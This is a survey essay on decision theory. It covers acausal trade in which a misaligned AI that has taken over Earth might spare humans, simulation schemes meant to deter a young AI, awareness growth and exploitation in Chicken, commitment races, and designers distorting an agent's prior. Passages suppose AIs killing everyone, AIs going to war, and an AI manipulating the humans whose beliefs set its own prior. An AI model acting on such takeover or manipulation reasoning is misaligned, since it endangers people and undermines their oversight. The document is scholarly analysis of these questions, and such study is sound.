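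This is a good answer to the objection about the small print, but the condition excludes only some priors and doesn't determine how much history to include. Faville suggests stopping late enough to pick out present-day humans, which favors them. Another commenter, TsviBT, imagined starting in the Triassic, when relatives of the crocodile might have had a 20% chance of eventually building an AI that served their interests, and humans only a 0.01% chance. From that starting point, an offer from the crocodile relatives' successors counts for 2,000 times as much as an equal offer from humanity's. An AI that has taken over Earth might then do better to consider what the crocodile relatives would have wanted.

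### The case for dealing with partners who don't exist

Faville gives two reasons why an AI would accept partners who turn out not to exist, when it could trade only with those who do. First, many humans care much more about avoiding disaster than about owning a few extra planets, so the AI they would have built can offer generous terms in the worlds where it exists. An AI that values resources for their own sake should find those terms attractive *ex ante*. Second, a larger pool of possible partners lets the AI be more selective.

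The disadvantage is that the AI is more likely to spend resources and get nothing back. A partner has to compensate it for this risk, as Omega does. Faville expects partners will often be able to.

Agents seeking insurance might be more cautious. They want to make a bad outcome less likely, so they gain little from a deal that is excellent on average but will probably leave them with nothing. Faville thinks they might prefer partners who really exist, especially those who exist in many branches. They could also start with risky trades that increase their expected resources, then exchange what they gain for safer guarantees.

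Faville estimates a 30% chance that some insurance trade would let humanity survive a misaligned AI to a substantial extent, assuming humanity wouldn't survive in some way that takes fewer resources. He adds a 15% chance of survival through something like the cooperation in large worlds that Treutlein models, and a 10% chance for schemes that look similar but differ in important ways. He offers these as rough guesses.

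Several things could prevent the trade even if the AI is updateless. It might have a better opportunity that requires all its resources immediately. Finding and predicting the humans' AI might take more resources than the AI would gain from the deal, although Faville thinks this is more likely for distant aliens than for an AI that took over Earth. The AI might dislike having humans around so much that nothing it is offered makes up for it. The humans' AI might also restrict what it will do with the planets it hands over. Matolcsi, for example, wouldn't allow anyone to be tortured on them. Faville is unsure how many AIs built on Earth would become updateless.

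### Other bidders for the same planet

Soares's other main worry was that humans would have competition. The AI can use Earth in only so many ways, and any agent with weight in its prior can make an offer. An AI in another world where humans lost might promise to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this AI turns its last planet into staples. If the prior gives that world more weight than the one where humans win, the other AI's offer could be better than the humans' offer.

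Including partners who don't exist makes this problem worse. It gives more weight to the humans who might have won, but also to every other civilisation and AI that might have existed. Faville counts the wider choice of partners as an advantage for the AI, but it weakens the position of each party bidding for the AI's help.

Faville doubts that the humans' offer would compete much with other offers. If sparing Earth brings the AI a net gain in expected resources, it can use the gain to make further trades, so accepting one offer doesn't mean giving up the rest. This works when the offers use different resources, but not if someone else wants Earth itself.

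Matolcsi thinks that few other agents would outbid humans for Earth. He would give up a galaxy in a world where humans won to keep Earth in a world where they lost. An AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than one expected planet to gain another. It could still make deals where serving two goals at once takes few extra resources, for instance by making objects that work as both paperclips and corkscrews, but those deals would not affect Earth. He also doesn't expect the descendants of other animals to bid for Earth, because no crow of 50 million years ago hoped that its descendants would make such a deal, while some of the humans who win will remember being afraid that an AI would kill their families.

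The survivors also have to know what to offer. Soares noted that the AIs in the lost worlds won't all want paperclips. Perhaps 1% want paperclips and another 1% want giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi proposes that the survivors pick a kind of AI at random, with each kind as likely to be picked as it was to be built. An AI that wants paperclips then loses a planet with probability 0.01 × (1 − p) and gains ten with probability 0.01 × p. The 0.01 cancels, so the threshold is still 1/11, and it would be the same with 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely kinds of AI. Matolcsi first assumed that the deal required many real branches in which survivors could make different choices. Greenblatt replied that an updateless AI with a reasonable prior would accept it even without a multiverse.

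Soares thought the survivors would guess badly which AIs had existed. He compared the problem to a gas that has spread from the corner of a box to fill it. It is easy to imagine a plausible arrangement of the particles, but extremely hard to find one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, survivors could easily imagine plausible lost civilisations and the AIs that destroyed them, but most of these would never have existed. If the survivors make an AI's chance of being selected 2ᴺ times too small, they have to offer it 2ᴺ times as much. With N at 50 and p at 0.15, they would have to offer about 6 × 10¹⁵ planets in exchange for Earth. Soares thought N could easily be 1,000.

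Soares withdrew this objection after Matolcsi offered him a bet and the two tried to agree on its terms. He accepted that the survivors' guesses need not match reality so closely, as long as an AI can't tell whether it is real or imagined by the survivors, and real and imagined AIs don't differ predictably in what they want. Under those conditions, AIs that accept the deal control more resources on average than AIs that refuse. He still expected the result to be strange rather than pleasant, because he thought aliens who happened to want copies of human minds would be more important buyers than humans honouring a bargain.

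### Bushnaq's counter-strategy

In the simulation version, the victorious humans run so many copies of the AI's early life that a young AI thinks it is probably in one of them and behaves well to earn the humans' reward. Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that won could also run copies, in which it rewards its younger self for ignoring humans.

The AI would have a large advantage because the prior gives its world more weight. Suppose the humans have a one-in-a-million chance of winning and would run a billion copies if they won, for an expected total of a thousand. The AI needs to run only 100,000 copies to reduce the humans' share to about 1%. To keep up, the humans would have to commit resources in inverse proportion to their chance of winning, which is as much as the ordinary trade would require.

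Bushnaq doubted that this arms race would happen, because a good decision theory wouldn't let the number of copies affect the choice. He compared the situation to Alice and Bob dividing a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight over it, Bob can expect a share roughly proportional to his small chance of winning, and threatening to simulate Alice afterwards doesn't increase that share. Humanity's share might keep it alive for anywhere from an hour to a billion years.

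If the survivors offered everything they had, the formula implies that an AI with linear utility and an equally large universe would give up at most p/(1 − p) of its own. That is about 18% if p is 0.15, but only a millionth if p is one in a million. Greenblatt thought that one part in a hundred million would probably be enough to keep people from being killed. Matolcsi added that running copies would take only a small part of the resources Bushnaq's strategy requires, since the AI would also have to reward the copies and outbid humans who care far more about Earth than it does.

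### Caring only about the real world

All these amounts assume that the surviving humans would honor the deal. Matolcsi wanted to commit himself to honoring it, because he feared that a million years after humanity's victory he would no longer see why he should give up ten good planets. Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, replied that nothing Matolcsi could do today would bind him then, just as an adult would ignore a childhood promise to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures.

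The AI has to allow for this. Let s be the probability that humans who win would hand over the planets. The AI then needs more than (1 − p)/(ps) planets in return for Earth. One commenter suggested that a young AI would set s at 1/2 and still accept the deal. But if p is 0.15, halving s doubles the number of planets needed to 11.3, so an offer of ten is no longer enough. With s at 1/2, ten is enough only if p is above 1/6.

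Anyone who can raise the AI's estimate of s can therefore reduce how much humans must offer the AI. Matolcsi writes that he published the proposal mainly to give a future AI evidence that humans would go through with it. This evidence is weak, because people who feared an AI takeover would have reason to publish such a promise whether or not they would keep it.

Anthony DiGiovanni agreed with Dai about commitments but asked how this fit with Dai's support for updateless decision theory, and why Dai's future self would follow that theory when it no longer served his interests. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed the theory, although he knew of no better specific approach. He added that if his future self did follow something like it, he would do so because it seemed right at the time, not because he had once promised to.

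DiGiovanni intrinsically cares only about the real world. He thinks people who defend acting as if one cared about nonexistent worlds usually appeal to norms of consistency over time, and he sees no independent reason to accept those norms. Following them anyway would mean pretending to have preferences he doesn't have.

Dai found this position puzzling. Someone who cares only about the real world, and is sure there is only one, would sometimes want to bind their later self, even though the later self knows more about which world is real. The conflict between the two selves would make sense if the person's values changed so that they cared only about the worlds they might still be in, but Dai thought this a strange way to be altruistic.

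DiGiovanni replied with the example of Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him from a cash machine when they arrive. The traveller wants the driver to predict payment, but once at the cash machine, they are better off keeping the money. DiGiovanni thinks the traveller's incentives have changed because of what they now know, and he wouldn't call this a change in values.

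His reply explains why someone who cares only about the real world might support Matolcsi's deal today. They don't yet know whether humans will win, and the deal improves their prospects in whichever world is real. But once humans have won, the payment does nothing for anyone who exists, unless the worlds where humans lost are real branches. They would then pay only if they had already bound themselves to do so, which Dai thinks is impossible.

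An AI that cared only about the real world would refuse for the same reason once it knew it had won. Matolcsi's simulations were partly meant for an AI like this, since it might spare Earth if it couldn't be sure its victory was real. He also thinks it quite plausible that the AI would not consider other worlds or simulations at all and would kill everyone.

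## A bargaining partner the prior left out

An AI that has never thought of the worlds where humans win can't judge how much sparing Earth is worth. Those worlds are missing from its prior, not just given a low weight, so updating on evidence will not add them. The AI might still think of them later, perhaps because somebody mentions them. Philosophers call this awareness growth. An updateless AI must then decide whether to keep following a policy it chose before it had thought of those worlds.

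### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues study this problem with a game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). Alice plays against a predictor that moves first, and she sees its move before choosing her own. Her best outcome, worth 0, is to dare after the predictor has swerved. She gets −1 if she swerves after it has dared, and −10 if they crash.

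The predictor may be one of two types. A normal predictor foresees Alice's whole policy and makes the best response to it. A "crazy" one dares whatever her policy is. Let p be the prior probability of the crazy type. If Alice always dares, a normal predictor swerves and a crazy one crashes into her, so her expected utility is −10p. If she instead swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1 for certain. Swerving is therefore the better policy if

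10p > 1,

that is, if p is greater than 1/10.

The comparison has the same structure as the counterfactual mugging. Once the predictor has dared, daring back leaves Alice 9 worse off than swerving. If the predictor is crazy, daring back gains her nothing in her own world. The Alice who faces a normal predictor benefits, because that predictor swerves in response to her policy and leaves her 1 better off. She should dare only if that world is more than nine times as probable as the one with the crazy predictor. An updateful Alice would never dare back, because by the time she has to choose, −1 is better than −10. A normal predictor would foresee this and always dare.

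### When the crazy type is missing from the prior

Now suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She plans to always dare, and she is certain that the predictor will swerve. But the predictor dares, and she realises only then that some predictors might dare whatever she does.

A closed-mindedly updateless Alice ignores the discovery and carries out her plan. She is consistent over time, but she crashes into every crazy predictor just because she failed to think of it earlier. In some cases she couldn't follow her plan at all. For example, a player who learns halfway through a board game that the rules forbid her planned move has to do something else, such as make the legal move closest to it.

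An open-mindedly updateless Alice asks what prior she should have had at the start, given everything she is now aware of. She then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. One way to set the prior is the principle of indifference, which gives hypotheses equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Here it gives the crazy type a probability of 1/2. Always daring is then worth −5, so the discovery changes her policy from daring to swerving.

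Macé and colleagues call this use of indifference unrealistic. They suggest that Alice might instead consider which kinds of evolution could produce opponents who like crashing. They also think the crazy type is a simplified version of something more plausible, such as an opponent committed to a fairness principle Alice has never heard of. If, after considering this, she assigns the crazy type a probability of 1/20, always daring is worth −0.5, so she dares, just as a closed-minded Alice would.

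In that case, an updateful Alice would do better in the actual world. A normal predictor would have foreseen Alice's dare and swerved, so this predictor's dare proves that it is crazy. The open-minded Alice adds the crazy type to her prior but doesn't count the predictor's dare as evidence for it, so she crashes even though she knows which type she is facing.

The result also depends on which possibility occurs to Alice. When she sees the predictor dare, she might instead become aware of the possibility that her senses are deceiving her and the predictor has really swerved. That would give her a reason to keep daring.

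### A predictor that dares on purpose

A normal predictor foresees what Alice will do whether or not she becomes aware of the crazy type. If becoming aware of it would make her swerve, the predictor's best move is to dare. Alice then thinks of the crazy type, revises her prior and swerves. If the predictor foresees that she would dare even after becoming aware of it, the predictor swerves, and she never thinks of the crazy type.

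| Alice's policy after the discovery | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected utility if p is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep daring | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Revise the prior and swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The predictor only has to make Alice think of something that is possible. It doesn't have to lie, or look crazy to anyone who had already considered the matter. The trick works only once, because the crazy type is then in Alice's prior and a later dare doesn't change it.

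Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have under its old policy. To be immune, Alice has to dare after the discovery, but if p is above 1/10, the best policy by her revised prior is to swerve. The same conflict can arise whenever a discovery leads an agent to a policy that is better on average over all possible worlds, but worse in the worlds where an adversary arranged the discovery.

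Macé and colleagues consider a compromise in which the agent is open-minded except where that would make it exploitable. In this game, that means Alice always dares, which leaves her 1 better off against a normal predictor and 9 worse off against a crazy one. They think the compromise puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, and they prefer the policy that is best under the revised prior.

Their preference is reasonable if Alice accepts the new prior. If she had known about both types from the start and thought them equally likely, she would have chosen to swerve, and a normal predictor would have dared. So the predictor gains no more from an open-minded Alice than from one who was fully aware all along.

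This defence assumes that the discovery leaves Alice with a complete picture, but whoever makes an agent aware of something can also choose what to leave out. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, analyse a similar problem in economics, where a buyer wants to hire a contractor but hasn't thought of all the costs a contractor might have. The contractor can tell her about further possible costs before she offers a menu of contracts.

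If the buyer has overlooked only high costs, every high-cost contractor wants to tell her about them, because otherwise she would not make an offer worth accepting. When there are three possible cost levels and she has overlooked only the highest, contractors at the two lower levels also want her to know about it, because they look better by comparison and earn more. With more than three levels, some of the lower-cost contractors may be worse off if she finds out. But if she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her.

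The cheaper contractors gain from the existence of an expensive kind, just as a normal predictor gains from the existence of a crazy one. The buyer stays unaware of low costs, and something similar can happen in trade between possible agents. Suppose A has one unit to give, and B knows of a possible agent C who would give more in return for it. B has no reason to mention C. An open-minded A might therefore revise its prior many times and still hear only of partners whose existence benefits whoever is informing it.

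Manipulating an agent in this way requires knowing how its beliefs will change. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) uses a transition rule to describe how an agent's beliefs can change when it becomes aware of something new. A predictor that dared because it expected Alice to assign the crazy type a probability of 1/2 would crash if she assigned it only 1/20.

### Reverse Bayesianism

How should an agent set its new prior? A popular proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. It requires an agent to keep the relative probabilities of the possibilities it already knew about. In the notation of *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), if π₀ gives the old probabilities and π₁ the new ones, then for any two old events E and F,

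π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F).

Reverse Bayesianism would protect existing deals. Suppose A gives its own world and B's world a probability of 1/2 each, then discovers C's world and gives it 1/3. The rule lowers the probabilities of the other two worlds to 1/3 each. The odds between them are still even, so A accepts the same rates from B as before. The discovery can affect B only by giving A another use for its resources.

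But reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much weight C should get. It also doesn't help Alice, whose original prior contained only one type of predictor. She has no ratio to preserve, so p can take any value, above or below 1/10.

Keeping the old ratios also seems wrong in some cases. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, discusses an example from Anna Mahtani. A guest in a flat hears somebody singing in the shower and thinks it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant the guest has thought of. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" therefore both have a probability of 1/2. The guest then realises that there might be a second tenant. If the two statements must stay equally probable, the chance that the second tenant is singing has to be zero.

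That example is a problem for versions of the rule that cover both statements. Pettigrew's own example also counts against a version restricted to the most specific possibilities. Someone thinks a friend is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. With no information about how common each position is, they might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4. This raises the odds of liberal to conservative from 1 to 2.

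Anyone can manipulate an agent who reasons like this by teaching it finer distinctions. If B points out that its world could have come about in two ways, A might double the odds of B's world relative to A's own, which halves the minimum A would accept from B for each unit A gives. Pettigrew remarks that getting a political position accepted as a main category can be a shrewd move. Alice's use of indifference has the same weakness. If she distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor and only one crazy kind, the crazy kind gets a probability of 1/11, and she goes back to daring.

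Macé and colleagues take another objection from Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who point out that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. *Unforeseen Evidence* deals with this by separating two steps. The agent first extends its probabilities to the new possibilities, then updates on whatever it has learned. Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which there is nothing to update on. An open-minded updateless agent needs this separation more than most agents do, because it takes the first step without the second. The predictor's dare gives Alice both a new hypothesis and evidence for it, and she is supposed to use only the hypothesis.

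### Leaving room for the unknown

Alice could have prepared for surprises by reserving some prior probability for the hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong. *Unforeseen Evidence* describes this kind of hypothesis as an event that contains whatever the agent does not yet understand. Each discovery divides that event further.

If Alice also follows reverse Bayesianism, the reserve limits what a manipulator can achieve. The crazy type's weight has to come from the reserve, because the ratio between the reserve and everything else must stay the same. With a reserve of 5%, p can't exceed 1/20, so Alice will keep daring and a normal predictor will swerve. With a reserve of 20%, p could be as high as 1/5, and the predictor might be able to make her swerve.

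So a small reserve makes Alice harder to exploit, but also more likely to crash into predictors that really are crazy. Nothing she knows at the start determines the right size for the reserve. She also can't easily choose a policy that accounts for it, because she can't say what daring would lead to in worlds she hasn't imagined.

Pettigrew doubts that strict rules are available for awareness growth. He applies six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating to it. All six support the same rule for responding to evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness growth. One permits any new probabilities, another imposes modest limits, and the third is implausibly strict.

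In Pettigrew's view, the arguments constrain an agent only while it still regards its prior as authoritative. New evidence rarely makes the agent stop regarding it that way, because the agent has usually considered in advance that it might receive that evidence. But an agent can't consider in advance a specific possibility it isn't yet aware of, so awareness growth often makes it realise that it would have started with different probabilities if it had known more. It may then choose a new starting point and update it on all its evidence. The open-minded updateless agent also chooses a new starting point, but doesn't update it on its evidence.

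Pettigrew also gives a reason not to keep the old prior unchanged. Suppose someone thinks a friend is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, with probability 1/3 each, and then realises that the friend might be a leftist. By their old probabilities, they should be willing to pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each original position, that pay £3 if correct. Together the bets break even if the friend holds one of those positions and lose £3 if the friend is a leftist, so the person can lose money but can't make any. A closed-minded Alice is in the same position, since she would pay £1 for a ticket that pays £1 if the predictor is normal and nothing otherwise.

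Most discoveries affect only a few related beliefs, however. Learning that the friend might be a leftist doesn't change anyone's estimate of the number of white rhinos. So an agent that discovers a new partner would not usually have to reconsider every deal it has made. But Pettigrew thinks no norm determines when a prior should lose its authority. After the same discovery, one agent might revise its prior and another might not, without either being irrational.

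### Acting on reconstructed credences

Meacham proposes a rule, cohesive decision theory, that an agent could follow without having bound itself to anything. The agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility by its initial credences. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Meacham doesn't discuss awareness growth, but what the rule implies for Alice depends on what "initial credences" means.

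If Alice's priors are the first probabilities she actually had, the crazy type gets no weight and she behaves like a closed-minded agent. Meacham is uncomfortable with this reading because it seems arbitrary to use an agent's first probabilities rather than, say, its last. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. On that reading, Alice can ask what weight the crazy type ought to have had, which makes her open-minded. A third reading uses the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation, who presumably would have thought of the crazy type.

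Agents rarely know what their initial credences were. In another version of the theory, the agent averages over the initial credences it might have had, weighting each by how likely it now seems. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that she would have given the crazy type 0.02 or 0.3. The average is 0.16, so always daring is worth −1.6 and she should swerve. If somebody convinced her that 0.02 was four times as likely as 0.3, the average would be 0.076 and she should dare. This version gives manipulators another way to change Alice's policy, by changing her beliefs about her initial credences.

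Meacham also sketches a rule for coordinating different agents. It assigns a strategy to every possible agent and evaluates the whole assignment by one objective ur-prior. This would give Armstrong's disembodied souls the common prior they lacked, but only if there is a single correct set of starting probabilities. Subjective Bayesians reject that condition because they think different agents can have different starting probabilities.

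One objection to all these proposals is that reconstructing a prior may be harder for logic than for physics. Alice could become aware of a mathematical statement and learn its proof at the same moment. To be open-minded, she would have to work out what probability she should have given it before seeing the proof, and there is no accepted method for doing that.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why Alice might rush to choose a policy even if thinking longer would improve her prior. In Chicken, the first driver to throw their steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then does best by swerving. More generally, an agent that chooses only by expected consequences will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will give in to credible threats itself. Such agents therefore want to commit before they learn what others have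 committed to.

An agent can lose a commitment race by working out what its opponent has already decided, even if the two live in different worlds, so committing first doesn't have to mean committing earlier in time. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. In acausal trade, others base their choices on predictions of how the agent thinks, so the agent can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking for long.

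In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Many years later they meet and go to war.

The disagreement could be small. Suppose the two AIs are dividing a resource, and the first AI's utility is its share, while the second's is the square root of its own share. If both get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution gives the first AI two thirds and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 62%. The two would fight over about 5% of the resource because neither had considered the other's idea of fairness before committing.

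Open-mindedness would let agents reconsider, but it might not end the race to commit. In a discussion of the proposal, Kokotajlo argued that agents could now race to commit to strange strategies, expecting others to become aware of those strategies, add them to their priors and adapt. The reply was that a fully aware agent would have wanted to adapt too. On this view, open-mindedness lets an agent keep thinking without being stuck with the prior it had when it first felt the need to commit. Kokotajlo accepted that an agent's reconstructed prior may be harder to influence than its updated beliefs, since behaviour the agent has already considered won't change the prior.

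Macé and colleagues give three reasons why an open-minded agent might nevertheless want to become closed-minded. Open-mindedness might take too much computation. The agent might expect future discoveries to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Or others might treat it better if it were closed-minded, for example because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and therefore makes a more effective commitment.

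### Whether freezing a prior is a trap

In 2024, Martín Soto argued that agents face a trade-off between learning and strategic commitment. If an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns, it can respond well to surprises, but others can exploit that dependence. If it ignores what it learns, others can't exploit it this way, but it is stuck with whatever it failed to understand when it committed to its prior. It can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

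Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented a related approach called timeless decision theory, objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. When such an agent learns something, it responds the way its past self would have wanted. It should never need to stay ignorant unless another agent is willing to take a loss to punish it for knowing.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and can even decide to behave like an updateful one. But its prior has to determine in advance which actions will depend on which information, and a bad prior may do so badly. Agents with different priors will also make different choices, so two updateless agents may both commit to aggressive policies that lead to a conflict. Soto knew of no convincing argument that most superintelligent AIs would avoid this.

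Yudkowsky's description works well for information that the past self had considered. Its implications are less clear for Alice, whose past self had never thought of crazy predictors and so had no wishes about them. She could say that her past self wanted her to dare whatever happened, or that it would have wanted her to use a better prior. Soto regards open-mindedness as a way to explore which partial commitments look beneficial, and doesn't think it removes the trade-off.

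In a separate discussion of commitment races, Yudkowsky suggested making it unprofitable to commit first. Suppose agents A and B have $10 to divide, and A thinks $5 each is fair. If B demands $6, A accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 to B on average, so B has no reason to make it.

The same idea helps Alice. Suppose the predictor's payoffs mirror hers, and it can foresee the probability with which she will dare but not the outcome of a random draw. If she answers a dare by daring with a probability just above 1/10, a normal predictor expects to lose slightly more than 1 by daring, so it swerves. Against a crazy predictor, she gets about −1.9 on average. Her expected utility is therefore about −1.9p. This is always better than the −10p she gets from always daring, and it is better than −1 when p is below about 53%. Even under the principle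 of indifference, she does slightly better by randomising than by swerving, and a normal predictor no longer gains by making her aware of the crazy type.

If the predictor can also foresee the draw, it dares exactly when she will swerve, and the threshold for p returns to 1/10. Macé and colleagues assume a predictor of this kind. Randomising also fails to deter opponents who won't change their behaviour. DiGiovanni similarly argued that strategies meant to prevent exploitation may not work on agents who have already committed to unfair demands, since they might not back down. Wei Dai had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he was describing properties a solution should have and had no way to derive one from first principles.

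## A designer who chooses the agent's prior

Nobody chose Alice's prior in the game of Chicken, but people who build an updateless agent have to choose its prior. Their choice determines which possible agents it will deal with and what terms it will accept. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* contains a thought experiment about this choice, in which the designers have discovered the correct human utility function and can build an updateless agent to maximise it. They still have to give the agent a prior.

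Demski's imaginary critic thinks designers should give the agent exactly their own prior. If the prior is too broad, the agent will sacrifice things the designers value for the sake of worlds they don't believe in, such as Lizard World. If it contains too much information, the agent will refuse deals the designers would gladly have made.

### Too informed, too broad or just different

Demski had given examples of these errors in the 2018 essay *Policy Alignment*, in which an AI knows the human utility function perfectly but maximises it using its own prior. In the first example, that prior includes the first million digits of π, while the human knows at most a hundred. Omega offers a counterfactual mugging over a digit that only the AI knows. Paying is the better policy by the human's prior, but the AI refuses and may even try to stop the human from paying.

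One commenter thought the AI was right, arguing that if it knew the winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket even if the human expected the ticket to lose. Demski replied that a human would approve of the AI buying tickets when it was confident if they trusted its beliefs about lotteries, and would otherwise have no reason to want it to buy them.

Demski also described a case where an AI that knows more gets less money. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the AI will take half the contents, and $10 if it predicts that the AI will take everything. If the AI starts out with a proof of how much is in the box, it sees no point in leaving half behind, so it takes everything and gets $10. An AI with a less informed prior could take half and get $500.

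The second example uses Solomonoff's prior, which may give some strange worlds more weight than ours. Omegas in one of those worlds might offer to promote human values there if the AI promotes alien values in most other universes, including this one. The AI could accept even if the humans it works for would be appalled. In the third example, the AI and the human disagree about whether a plan will turn out well because their priors differ, though the AI's is neither broader nor better informed. There is no time to test the plan, and an AI that relies on its own prior goes ahead with it.

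Demski proposes that the AI instead choose the action with the highest expected utility according to the human's probabilities. The AI still needs its own beliefs to work out what the human believes, but it won't carry out a plan that it knows the human would expect to end badly. It can outperform the human because it can search through more plans and use any prediction method the human trusts.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that even if an agent shares its principal's goals, the principal should be willing to let it make every possible decision only if she defers completely to its expectations. The alternative requires a designer to defer this much about how much weight to give Lizard World, which few designers would do.

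However, a designer can have good reasons to pick an agent with a different prior. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), a principal delegates a choice to an agent that first gathers information about the options. The principal may do best with an agent whose prior differs from hers. Its choices will be somewhat biased from her point of view, but it may seriously consider more options than an agent with her prior would.

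### Designers who don't know their own prior

The critic's advice is hard to follow if the designers aren't sure what their prior is. In that case, the critic suggests that the agent should study humans, estimate their prior and act on the estimate. Demski asks whether the agent should be updateless about this too.

Suppose the designers have narrowed their prior down to two candidates. One gives B's world a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.75, with A's world getting the rest. B will produce three units for A in its own world if A gives up one unit. An agent that averages the candidates gives B's world 0.38, so it expects to gain 1.14 units and lose 0.62, and it accepts. If it later discovers that the first candidate was the humans' real prior, an updateless agent will still give up the unit, even though under that prior the trade loses 0.99 expected units and gains only 0.03.

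With higher stakes, this could be catastrophic from the humans' point of view, so the critic agrees that the agent should update on which prior is right. Demski answers that people are also still learning which prior to use, so they shouldn't commit to their current guess either. The critic takes this to be uncertainty about what people believe, but Demski thinks it is closer to uncertainty about which beliefs they would endorse.

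If an agent learns its prior from people, anyone who can influence those people, including the agent itself, can change its deals. A commenter on *Policy Alignment* worried that if the AI could win approval for a plan by explaining it, the AI could manipulate its own target. Using the humans' beliefs from a fixed date would prevent this but would preserve their confusions. Wei Dai pointed out that he would happily change his prior if somebody solved certain philosophical problems for him, so it might contain nothing that an AI should copy uncritically. Demski replied that a policy chosen using such a prior would allow for this, and might use a lot of computing power to look for arguments that would change Dai's mind. Demski also doubted that any prior was good enough to lock in forever.

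### A prior chosen to get a better price

These designers all want a prior that represents them faithfully, but in a negotiation they might do better with one that doesn't. Suppose A and B face the earlier deal, with the same losses and gains, and both agents' designers consider the two worlds equally probable. If the designers give their agents this prior, the exchange rate can be anywhere between 1/3 and 3 units from B for each unit from A.

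Now A's designer sets A's odds of B's world at 1/8. A then demands more than 2.67 units, which B will still pay.

| A's odds | B's odds | A needs t above | B needs t below | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 | Yes |
| 1/8 | 1 | 2.67 | 3 | Yes, on terms that favour A |
| 1/10 | 1 | 3.33 | 3 | No |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 1/8 | 8 | 2.67 | 0.38 | No |

Suppose each agent has ten units and they use the Nash bargaining solution. With honest priors, each gives all ten and gains 20, measured in units of its own world. If A's odds are 1/8, B still gives ten but A gives only about 3.5. Measured by the designers' real odds, A's gain rises to about 26.5 and B's falls to about 0.6. The total falls from 40 to 27 because A keeps resources that would have produced three times as much for B.

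A's designer could gain slightly more with odds just above 1/9. At 1/9 or below, there is no deal and A gains nothing, so a designer who is unsure of B's limit has a reason to hold back. The distortion is also riskier if B's designer distorts B's prior too. When each shifts the odds in its own agent's favour by a factor of three or more, no price suits both agents. If the designers choose at the same time, each wants its agent's limit to fall just short of the other's. Any price between 1/3 and 3 could then be a stable outcome. A failure to trade could also be stable if each designer expects the other's agent to demand so much that no deal is worth having.

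A isn't bluffing when it rejects 2.5 units, because by its own prior it would lose from the exchange. But the same prior governs its other decisions, so A would also refuse a one-for-one trade with a third party in B's world, even though its designer would want it to accept. The designer could avoid this by giving A an honest prior and a minimum offer that it required only from B.

### Whether the other side would give in

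Economists call this tactic strategic delegation. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, trace the idea back at least to Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 discussed binding public contracts with third parties as a way to commit oneself. In their example, one player makes either a low offer, which gives her $5 and the other player $1, or a high offer, which gives her $1 and him $5. If he rejects the offer, both get nothing. If he plays in person, he accepts the low offer. But if he hires a delegate under a "tough" contract, which pays the delegate only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and the first player can see the contract, she makes the high offer.

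A prior with odds of 1/8 has the same effect as the tough contract. Englmaier (2010), in *Commitment in R&D tournaments via strategic delegation to overoptimistic managers*, studies an even closer parallel, in which firms commit themselves through a manager's beliefs instead of a contract. Managers who overestimate their chances of winning a research race put in less effort, so the firms waste less trying to outspend one another. In the only symmetric equilibrium, every firm hires such a manager. Unlike a human manager, who might eventually learn from experience, an updateless agent would keep using the odds it was built with.

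All this depends on whether B knows A's prior. As Koçkesen and Ok explain, Katz showed in 1991 that secret contracts leave the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged. When the first player in their example can see that she faces a delegate but can't see the contract, she can still make a low offer if she thinks there is at least a 1/5 chance that the contract is "weak" and rewards the delegate for accepting anything. Koçkesen and Ok consider this belief unreasonable because nobody would pay a delegate to do what they would have done themselves, so hiring one is a sign of toughness.

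That inference is weaker for possible agents, because people have many reasons to build an AI besides driving a hard bargain. If B wrongly expects an honest prior and offers a one-for-one trade, the distortion only makes A turn down a good deal. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the contract can't be renegotiated. If A's designer could replace the prior later, B would have to predict the replacement too.

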